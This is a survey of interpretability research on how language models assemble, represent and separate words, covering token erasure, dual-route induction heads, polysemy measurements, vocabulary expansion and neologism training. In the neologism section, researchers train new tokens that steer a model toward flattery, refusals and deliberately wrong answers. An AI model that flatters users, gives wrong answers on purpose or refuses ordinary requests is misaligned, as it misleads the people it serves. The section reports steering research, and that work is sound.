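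Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three models exam-style questions one character at a time. Depending on the model and the test, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens became readable in the hidden states. The team then took the hidden states at each recovered token's characters and subtracted the part that lay along the token's output vector. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onward but hardly changed when they started later, apparently because the model had already used the word by then.

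Recovery alone does not explain how well a model handles spelled-out text. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B on every test, but its accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points, while Qwen's fell by only 2 to 9. Timing may be part of the reason, because most of Llama's recovery happened in the middle and late layers.

### Token erasure

If the layers build a state for the whole word, information about its pieces might fade. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify from a hidden state the token at that position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

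A linear probe can no longer read the word's separate pieces, but "erasure" is probably too strong a term for this. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, Llama 2 7B could often write out all the pieces of a word from its last state, so the spelling must still be recoverable in some form.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a method for listing a model's implicit vocabulary, meaning the groups of tokens that it treats as units. They gave every sequence of n tokens a score:

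ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here q is the last token of the sequence. A probe at token t predicts the token i places away, and δ(t, i) is how much the probability it gives to the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9. The sum runs over every token t in the sequence and over i = −1 and −2. A term is added if the token being predicted lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies before the start.

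For "Calgary", which Llama 2 splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the score has seven terms. One measures how much the state at "ary" loses information about "ary" itself. Three more measure how much the state at "g" loses information about "Cal", and how much the state at "ary" loses information about "Cal" and about "g". Loss in any of these four terms raises the score. The other three terms measure the loss of information about tokens before "Cal", which lowers it. A sequence therefore scores highly if its states lose information about its own tokens but not about the tokens before it. The method divides a document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap, then averages the scores of sequences that occur more than once.

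On 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3 8B it produced about 900, of which only 5% were multi-token words or names. Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many entries, so more words are already single tokens. Its list also included longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". These phrases may be real units for the model or errors, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent list to check them against.

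For Llama 2 7B, the method also found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, whereas Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to repeat 77% of such words from at least one layer. The erasure effect is good evidence that the last token of a word is special, but the method's list of the model's words is far from complete.

### Separate routes for spelling and meaning

A model also seems able to use parts of an assembled word separately. Attention in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads. Researchers already knew that some heads copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of copying head, which attends to the end of a multi-token word. These heads raise the probability of the word's second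 token before the model has written the first, which suggests that they carry the word as a whole.

In four models, the team replaced the output of either the token-copying heads or the whole-word heads with its average over unrelated text. Without the token-copying heads, the models could no longer copy random strings of tokens. Without the whole-word heads, they got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms. They could still copy ordinary English words after either change, because either kind of head could do it. The pattern was clear in three of the models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

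Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B, and the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. They compare this to a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They also took the outputs of 80 whole-word heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". So these heads mostly carry the word's meaning, which the model can express in whichever language the prompt calls for.

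The same distinction appears within individual hidden states. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the two kinds of head as filters on the states of Llama 2 7B. With the whole-word filter, Athens − Greece + China gave Beijing, and accuracy on such analogies was 80%, compared with 47% on unfiltered states. The token filter worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Each filter still worked when they reduced it to 256 of 4,096 dimensions. It might therefore be possible to change an assembled word's meaning or its spelling without changing the other.

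### Turning assembled words into vocabulary entries

Kaplan and colleagues used assembled words to expand the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B without changing its existing weights. For each word with several tokens, they found the earliest layer from which Patchscopes could recover it and took the hidden state at that layer. They skipped words that Patchscopes could not recover from any layer.

A state from layer 5 cannot be used directly as an input vector, because the layers arrange their states differently from the embedding matrix. To convert it, Kaplan and colleagues used the words that the tokenizer already keeps whole, for which they had both the states and the vectors. From these they calculated the rotation (possibly including a reflection) that best lines up the states with the input vectors, and another for the output vectors. A short training run then adjusted one correction matrix for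 input and one for output. All the new words shared these matrices, so the training did not tune each word separately.

They compared the result with the original model and with a simpler expansion, in which a new word's vector starts as the average of its pieces' vectors. The figures are the share of next tokens each model predicted correctly. For the added words, predicting the word's old first piece also counted as correct for the expanded models.

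| Text | Words counted | Original | Averaged pieces | Assembled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | all | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| | added | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | all | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| | added | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | all | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |
| | added | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |

Adding the assembled words barely changed overall accuracy and cut the number of tokens needed to encode the texts by 10.5 to 14.5%. The model still sometimes used the old spellings. On English Wikipedia, 17.1 points of the 28.4% came from predicting the new token, and the rest came from starting to spell the word in pieces. In Arabic, nearly all of the corresponding figure came from the new token.

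Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, tried the method in fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model from Alibaba. That model's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, as for English. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, vectors from assembled words beat the other starting vectors by about 20 points. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the pieces worked best, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' English results. This may be because Mehta and colleagues then trained the vectors, which could have let a poor starting vector catch up. Assembled vectors did badly in languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic, presumably because its layers never learned to assemble those words well.

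Mehta and colleagues also found that models build parts of a word before the whole word. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could read "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth.

### Where an assembled word is

These results partly meet the first of the four conditions, that an assembled word can be located. Researchers can identify the position where the word forms and the layers that form it. But several layers form the word in sequence, and the location changes with the model and the way the word is split. Kaplan and colleagues call the inner lexicon "soft" partly because the model might store the same word in more than one layer.

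The word's content also moves from its last piece to later tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) put words into a prompt that continued with an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and built a vector for each word from the hidden states of that sentence. They tested five models with 8 to 70 billion weights on 500 single-token words that they had split in two, such as "air" + "port". The vector was closest to the direction for the right word in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors made from the pieces. Replacing one concept's vector with another's also shifted the models' answers towards the replacement, so the models use these vectors.

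None of this shows that an assembled word is separable. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted updates, they changed what the model computed for one occurrence of a word, but they didn't change the weights that produced those updates. Those weights may also help build many other words. The experiments don't show that the assembled state is self-sufficient either, because a vector that only identified the word would pass most of the same tests.

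The state still works when researchers paste it into another prompt in the same model, but moving it to the model's vocabulary or to another model requires a conversion. Kaplan and colleagues needed a rotation to map states from a middle layer to the vocabulary, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a learned mapping to patch states from one model into a larger one.

Someone who wants to change how a model treats "flugelhorn" could edit the rows for "ug" or "horn", but that would affect every other word that contains those tokens. Editing the layers that assemble the word could affect words that share no tokens with it. Giving the word its own row avoids both problems, but then the edit applies only where the tokenizer uses the new entry, and the layers can still assemble the word from its original tokens.

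## One word in different contexts

Most tokenizers treat "bank" as a single token, so unlike "flugelhorn" it has its own row in the embedding matrix. The model looks up that same row whether the text is about a loan or a river, so "bank" is a good test of whether an input vector can be sufficient on its own.

### One vector for several senses

Word2vec and a similar method, GloVe, offer the simplest case, because they have no layers to adjust a word's vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector contains. Suppose someone labelled every "bank" in the training text with its sense and trained a separate vector for each label. Under a simplified model of how text is generated, the ordinary vector is approximately the average of these sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs.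 Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, writes this out for three senses of "bank":

v_bank ≈ p_finance v_finance + p_river v_river + p_seat v_seat

Each sense's weight is its share of all occurrences, so the three weights add up to one. If 80% of occurrences were about money, 15% about rivers and 5% about seats, the weights would be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

The proof uses a simpler result, that in the same model of text a word's vector is roughly a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. If 80% of the passages containing "bank" are about money, they make up 80% of the weight in that average, and a linear function preserves the proportions.

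Arora and colleagues tested the prediction by creating ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. The cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors and the predicted mixtures averaged 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs.

Moving such a vector moves it for every sense of the word at once, including the rare ones. Arora and colleagues could still approximately recover the separate senses by describing every word's vector as a combination of directions from a shared set of about 2,000. One sense of "tie", for example, used a clothing direction that "shoe" and "jacket" also used.

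The proof doesn't cover the input vectors of a modern language model, which training shapes through many layers.

### How the layers separate the senses

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses words like "current", which occurs in "electric current", "current account" and "ocean current", to study how a model separates senses. The input vector is the same each time, so only position and context can make the hidden states differ.

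Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's hidden states differ between sentences in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. The states grew less alike in the upper layers. He also approximated each word's states with multiples of the single vector that fit them best. After he subtracted what the same method would explain for a random set of words, these vectors accounted for less than 5% of the variation on average, in every layer.

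Some of the words whose states varied most were "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but occur in many kinds of sentence. So the models were not simply assigning each word one of a short list of senses.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) looked at words with clearly different meanings, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the word's hidden states in the two sentences. For words with unrelated meanings, the table gives the mean distance for GPT-2 and the median distance for the other models.

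| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. But the next-token predictions the team read from them with the logit lens kept diverging and differed most in the last layers. Two late states can therefore have high cosine similarity and still lead to very different next words.

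Some of the distance may not come from the difference in sense. One of the team's examples is "The bank of the river was muddy", where the model has processed only "The" before it reaches "bank", which is too little to determine the sense. The team checked that the distances were larger than those between "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and in "The mouse chased the cat". A stricter control would compare two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

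Scott and colleagues also replaced the hidden state in one sentence with the state from the other, then compared the model's ten most likely next tokens with those for the sentence the state came from. The overlap was 23 to 34% for early layers, 66 to 79% for middle layers and about 95% for late layers. The overlap for late layers is nearly guaranteed because the model calculates its prediction from the final state. The middle-layer figures are better evidence that the state at one position carries the word's sense, along with whatever else in the context affects the next token.

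### Separating the word from its grammatical class

These experiments show that hidden states change with context, but not how much of a state belongs to the word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, approached this through words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the hidden states of word i over its occurrences in class c, called the result M[i,c], and split it into four parts:

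M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average over all the words and classes, α(i) is how far the word's own average lies from μ, and β(c) is the same for the class. The interaction, γ(i,c), is whatever is left, and it belongs to the combination of that word with that class. A real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same for each. Suppose that for one of them the averages are:

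| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| "run" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Then μ is 5. The word effect α is +2 for "walk" and −2 for "run", and the class effect β is −1 for nouns and +1 for verbs. The sum of these terms for "walk" as a verb is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, but the actual value is 9, so γ is +1. By the same method, γ is −1 for "walk" as a noun, +1 for "run" as a noun and −1 for "run" as a verb.

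The gap between verb and noun is 4 for "walk" and 0 for "run", so the average of 2 describes neither word. Squaring each effect and adding over the four combinations of word and class gives 16 for the word, 4 for the class and 4 for the interaction, so the word accounts for two-thirds of the total.

The averages come from a limited number of sentences, so chance differences between sentences would end up in γ, the remainder. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences into halves, did the calculation on each half and counted only the structure on which the halves agreed. On artificial data with no interaction, the method wrongly detected one about 5% of the time, as intended.

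They applied it to six small models with 125 million to 1.4 billion weights. Three are Pythia models, trained on a broad range of text, and three are OPT-BabyLM models, trained on a much smaller amount of text of the kind available to children. They tested 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The table gives the noun and verb results in the last layer, as percentages of the variation between individual occurrences. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the others.

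| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Particular context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 36.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 56.4 |
| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 31.2 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 61.6 |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 69.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 67.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 69.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 72.0 |

The results for subjects and objects were similar, except that the interaction was smaller, at 2 to 3%. Across both tests the word itself explained 19 to 38% of the variation, the interaction 2 to 8%, and the particular context 56 to 72%. In both families the word's share was smaller in the larger models.

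So the word and its class don't determine most of what distinguishes one occurrence from another. The 19 to 38% attributed to the word doesn't all come from its input vector, because it includes everything the layers add whenever they process that word. Ethayarajh's figure of under 5% instead measures how well one direction accounts for the variation among a single word's occurrences.

The interaction was almost absent at the input, where "walk" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, and grew with depth. In the last layer it made up 5 to 24% of the structure that remains after leaving out the particular context.

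These models read from left to right, so the noun and verb uses of "walk" can differ only because of the words before them. The interaction might therefore just reflect those words, such as "the" before a noun. Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map on words outside the test set to predict a word's hidden state from the state just before it. In the last layer, its predictions accounted for only 8 to 21% of the interaction. The rest seems to depend on how the layers process a particular word together with its context.

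### What remains after removing the class direction

Adjusting one shared direction might change whether a model treats words as nouns or verbs. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the differences between words and accounted for less than 1% of the word effect, so removing it would leave "walk" and "run" almost as distinct as before.

Removing the shared noun–verb direction would also leave much of the class information in place. Houghton and colleagues removed it from every hidden state, then trained a separate classifier for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. In the last layer, the classifiers were right 94% of the time for the largest Pythia model and 90% for the largest OPT-BabyLM model. For subjects and objects, accuracy was 84% and 80%, respectively. With the labels shuffled, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

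The classifier's success shows that removing the one direction that all nouns or all verbs share is not enough to remove their class. It doesn't show that the model uses the remaining information about class. Part of the success may also come from recognising typical contexts, because the classifier worked on single occurrences, which contain traces of the surrounding words as well as the interaction.

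### An interaction that nobody planted

An interaction might arise because words are irregular. "Walk" as a noun has uses that nobody could predict from "walk" and "noun" separately, and a model that learned them would need to store information about the combination. To test whether an interaction requires irregularity, Houghton and colleagues invented languages in which they controlled it. Each language had 60 words, 4 classes and 400 possible contexts, and a formula set how much the word, the class, their interaction and the context influenced the next token. They then trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict that token.

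In some of the languages the interaction was zero, so the effects of word and class were additive. Networks with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. Networks without a ReLU cannot develop one because they are purely linear, and linear functions preserve sums.

The ReLU can create an interaction between a word and its class. Suppose the word contributes +2 for "walk" and −2 for "run", and the class contributes +1 for a verb and −1 for a noun. The sums for "walk" are 3 as a verb and 1 as a noun, and those for "run" are −1 and −3. After the ReLU they are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Changing the class from noun to verb therefore adds 2 to the output for "walk" and nothing to the output for "run", although it adds 2 to both sums before the ReLU.

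In the widest networks, the unplanted interaction typically made up only about 0.6% of the structure, compared with 5 to 24% in the language models. So the design of the network may explain why some interaction appears, but probably not why it is so much larger in models trained on real text. Whatever the cause, changing a word's vector by a fixed amount need not have the same effect in all of the word's uses.

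### When one word looks like two concepts

Researchers face a related problem when they study individual neurons, the numbers that a feed-forward network calculates before it writes its update. Many neurons respond to texts that seem to have nothing in common, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A neuron that responds strongly to texts about lenders and texts about riversides may just be responding to the word "bank" if all those texts contain it, but a researcher could conclude that the neuron combines two unrelated concepts.

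Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. For pairs of sentences, they compared the neurons' responses at the target word and calculated the overlap as a cosine similarity. They used four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
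|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money), "lender" | "bank" (money), "kitchen" |

Their measure, the lexical contribution ratio, compares the average overlap O in the four cells:

R_lex = (O_same word only − O_same meaning only) / (O_both the same − O_both different)

A positive R_lex means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a small rise on the way. In Llama 2 13B, it began at 0.91 and reached a minimum of 0.25. It was above zero at every layer in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion weights.

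If the contributions of word and meaning add, as the study's checks suggest they nearly do, R_lex is their difference divided by their sum. The word's share of the overlap is then (1 + R_lex)/2, which is 87% in GPT-2's first layer and about 65% in its last. The name is slightly misleading, because the last layer's R_lex of 0.29 could be misread as a 29% share. Word form remains the larger influence on these neurons even after the layers have used the context.

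Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that standard scores had flagged as responding to unrelated concepts. Among pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, about 57% shared a word form. This figure applies only to texts containing ambiguous words, and it is not the share of neurons that were misclassified. When they corrected the scores, 6.5 to 10.4% of GPT-2's flagged neurons lost that label. They call this a conservative estimate because the correction considered only the 50 strongest word-form neurons for each word.

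Fewer than 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 distinguished strongly between the two senses of a word. A classifier that used only those neurons identified the sense 91% of the time, compared with 42% for neurons that responded alike to both senses. Either group let it identify the word itself about 85% of the time. Switching off the neurons selective for one sense made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences that used that sense and had much less effect on sentences that used the other. Switching off the same number of neurons that responded alike to both senses had little effect on either.

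They found the same overlap in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's hidden states into more interpretable features. Depending on the model and layer, 18 to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded alike to both senses, and an autoencoder four times larger separated the senses no better. Their most striking example was a feature that responded alike to different senses of 232 words. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it probably tracks something more general than any one word and is weak evidence for a response to word form.

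### Word form in sentence vectors and edits

Word form also influences how models represent whole sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with groups of three sentences. Each group had an original, a paraphrase, and a decoy that kept most of the original's words but changed its meaning. For example, the three could be "The dog chased the cat", "The cat fled from the dog" and "The cat chased the dog". At each layer, they turned the sentences into vectors and checked whether the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the decoy.

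Models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families made errors at every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Other models, trained specifically to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, did almost perfectly when the decoy changed a name or other entity, but struggled when it changed a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the current token from its hidden state, and found that word form does not fade steadily through the layers. The token was easy to identify in the early layers, hardest around the middle of the model and easier again later, before getting harder near the end. Sentence vectors from around the same middle layers also did poorly on several tests of meaning, so a layer where the word is hard to identify does not necessarily represent meaning well. Scott and colleagues found the senses of ambiguous words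 furthest apart in the middle layers, but they compared states at a single word, while Rizwan and colleagues' tests of meaning used one vector for the whole sentence.

The influence of word form on hidden states can cause errors in tools that compare them. BERTScore rates a summary by how closely its states match those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write decoys with a lot of shared wording that were not summaries, and BERTScore rated the decoy at least as highly as the human-written summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model gives to the text, did the same in 20%.

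Editing a model's weights to change one fact can also change its responses to prompts about unrelated facts. After edits made with a method called AlphaEdit, the model's first choice of next token changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts worded like the edited statement and 49.3% of those worded quite differently. Shared wording therefore explains only a small part of the damage.

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to limit this spread between a word's senses. They used ROME, another method for editing facts, but protected the neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense. Their score for how well an edit stayed within the intended sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain. If word form were the main reason that edits spread between senses, the gain would probably have been larger.

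### Exchanging "small" for "hot" across languages

The input vector of "small" can't carry its meaning into French, because "petit" has its own row in the embedding matrix. The hidden states might carry over better between languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

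Their method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of 30 million features, trained to reproduce what the feed-forward networks do while being easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced the answer. At the word "small", one group of features in the early layers appeared to represent size. Later features represented the task of finding an opposite, and another group represented the language of the text.

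To test this account, the team suppressed the size features at "small" and activated heat features taken from an English prompt about "hot". They did the same at "petit" in the French prompt and at its Chinese equivalent. In all three languages, the model answered with an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt, so the heat features were not tied to the English word.

The team also changed the other two parts separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a word similar to "small", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning. A later study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), changed a model's output language by intervening on a small set of features in its final layers.

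These results seem to be the best evidence that part of a word's meaning can be portable, but Lindsey and colleagues exchanged only part of the representation of "small". They found many features that seemed to respond only to the words "small" and "hot", and chose the ones with the most influence on the answer. The experiment shows that the size features were enough to determine which opposite the model gave, but not that they contain what the model knows about "small" in "small talk" or "small print".

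The exchanged heat features also depended on later layers to find the opposite of "hot" and put it into the right language. Some of this happens in attention, which the method doesn't explain. The exchange applied to only one occurrence of the word.

To make the model produce a synonym instead of an opposite, the team had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, though the change began to take effect at about four times. In a separate experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that they fitted less naturally into the rest of the computation.

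The features were not equally shared across languages either. Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three traced diagrams. More generally, features in the middle layers overlapped most between translations of the same text, while those near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. The shared features were also more strongly connected to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

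Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. The antonym experiment therefore shows that such an exchange is possible, but not how often it would work for other words. They also made all the exchanges within one model, so the results don't show that the features would work in another.

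## Teaching a frozen model a new word

The experiments so far began with words the model had already been trained on. Its layers had learned to process each word alongside thousands of others, so changing one could affect others. A neologism, a new token that appears in no training text, has no such learned connections. Researchers can add one to a frozen model and train only its input vector, so a neologism should be the easiest word to change in isolation, if any word can be.

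Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) because they think people and models sort the world into different concepts and need new words to talk about them. Text without the new word gets exactly the same output as before, because the model never looks up the new row. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore zero on all such text, including text nobody has tested. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this.

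The guarantee holds only if the model cannot write the new word. Hewitt and colleagues ensured this by setting the token's logit to minus infinity. Otherwise the token would take probability from the other tokens at every position. Adding a fourth token with a logit of 1 to the earlier three-token example would lower the other probabilities from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.644, 0.237 and 0.032. Each falls by about 9%, so the ratios between them stay the same. The effect would be mild until the model wrote the new word, after which the word's vector could influence everything that followed.

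### The training procedure

In their later study of Gemma-3-4B-IT, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, such as short answers or flattery. The procedure for each word was:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and a row to the embedding matrix. Fill the row with a copy of the vector for a neutral word. They used "accurate" for the three concepts to do with length and "single" for the other four.
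2. Take 700 varied questions and add a request containing the new word to each, such as "Give me a {new word} answer."
3. For each prompt, collect a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses after an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible", and the rejected ones reflect Gemma's normal behaviour.
4. Adjust the new vector by gradient descent (many small steps that each reduce the training error) so that the chosen responses become more likely. Keep everything else frozen.

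The training examples never define the word. Its vector simply moves towards whatever values make the frozen layers produce the chosen responses.

The training objective, APO-up, compares the model's current probabilities p with the probabilities p₀ from before training. For a prompt x, let y_c be the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The changes in their log-probabilities are

Δ_c = ln p(y_c | x) − ln p₀(y_c | x)

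Δ_r = ln p(y_r | x) − ln p₀(y_r | x)

and training minimises

L = −ln σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − ln σ(βΔ_c)

Here σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how quickly further gains stop reducing the loss. The first term falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) write the loss this way in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Hewitt and colleagues print one sign differently in both of their papers, which seems to be a misprint because it doesn't fit their written description.

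The second term keeps training from making both responses less likely. Suppose β is 0.2, the chosen response gains 10 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 5. The first term is then 0.05 and the second is 0.13. If the chosen response instead loses 10 and the rejected one loses 25, the first term is still 0.05, but the second rises to 2.13, so training avoids this outcome. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues saw both probabilities fall when they used the first term alone, and the model's text degenerated.

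### How well the new words work

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions and measured how far it closed the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training data. At 0% the word made no difference, and at 100% the answers matched the training data. The last two columns of the table give the results of replacing the new word with English that the model had offered as its meaning.

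| Concept | Normal answers | Training data | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery (score from 1 to 10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
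| Refusal (score from 1 to 10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers (score from 1 to 10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The word for long text is the exception, raising the average length to only about 1,040 words. A detailed English instruction to write at overwhelming length did hardly better, so the limit probably comes from how much this small model will write on request rather than from the vector.

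Answers could close the gap and still be worse in other ways, so a test on five harder concepts from a benchmark called AxBench also measured their quality. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, being fluent and doing what the user had asked. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. On four concepts, including references to islands and forms of the word "write", the new word came within 0.03 of the training data's overall score. On the fifth, references to payments and salaries, every answer showed the concept but fewer followed the original request, and the new word scored 1.54 overall against the training data's 1.72.

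Gemma itself wrote the training responses for these five concepts, working from an English description of each one. The new word therefore gave users a shorter way to ask for something the model could already do.

The new words also combine with ordinary grammar to some extent. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on responses that a smaller Gemma model had itself rated highly. The training never used "not", but when they asked for an "extremely not good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", the model refused. It often rated refusals lowest.

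However, a word trained in only one sentence pattern depends partly on that pattern. Averaged over five concepts, Hewitt and colleagues' words closed 101% of the gap when prompts used the training sentence, 75% when the wording varied, and 52% when a prompt contained two of the new words. Training on sixteen patterns, some of them negated, for ten times as many steps raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

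Park and colleagues compared the method with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. They trained the open model Mistral 7B Instruct to give short answers or answers suitable for schoolchildren. The new word had 4,096 trainable numbers, and the LoRA matrices had about 3.4 million.

| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
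| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% (median answer: 86.9%) | 60.3% |
| English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

LoRA's negative average came from answers that repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and didn't tune them for LoRA, so this is weak evidence that new words work better than fine-tuning. The comparison with an English instruction is more informative, because the instruction needed no training and did about as well or better. In the last row, most of the child-friendly style disappeared when the prompt contained both words, which shows that words with separate vectors can still interfere with each other.

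### Three words trained together

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words jointly on competing concepts. "Short" meant brief answers, and "numerical" meant answers with more numbers. "Likely" meant answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would give a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality for which people have no everyday word.

They compared the words with few-shot prompting, which puts five examples of the desired kind of answer into the prompt. For combinations, the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the requested concepts.

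| Request | Few-shot prompting | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Few-shot prompting won clearly on "short" and narrowly on "numerical" and on the two together, presumably because the examples in the prompt make those qualities easy to see. The new words won whenever the request included "likely", except for a tie when "likely" was paired with "short".

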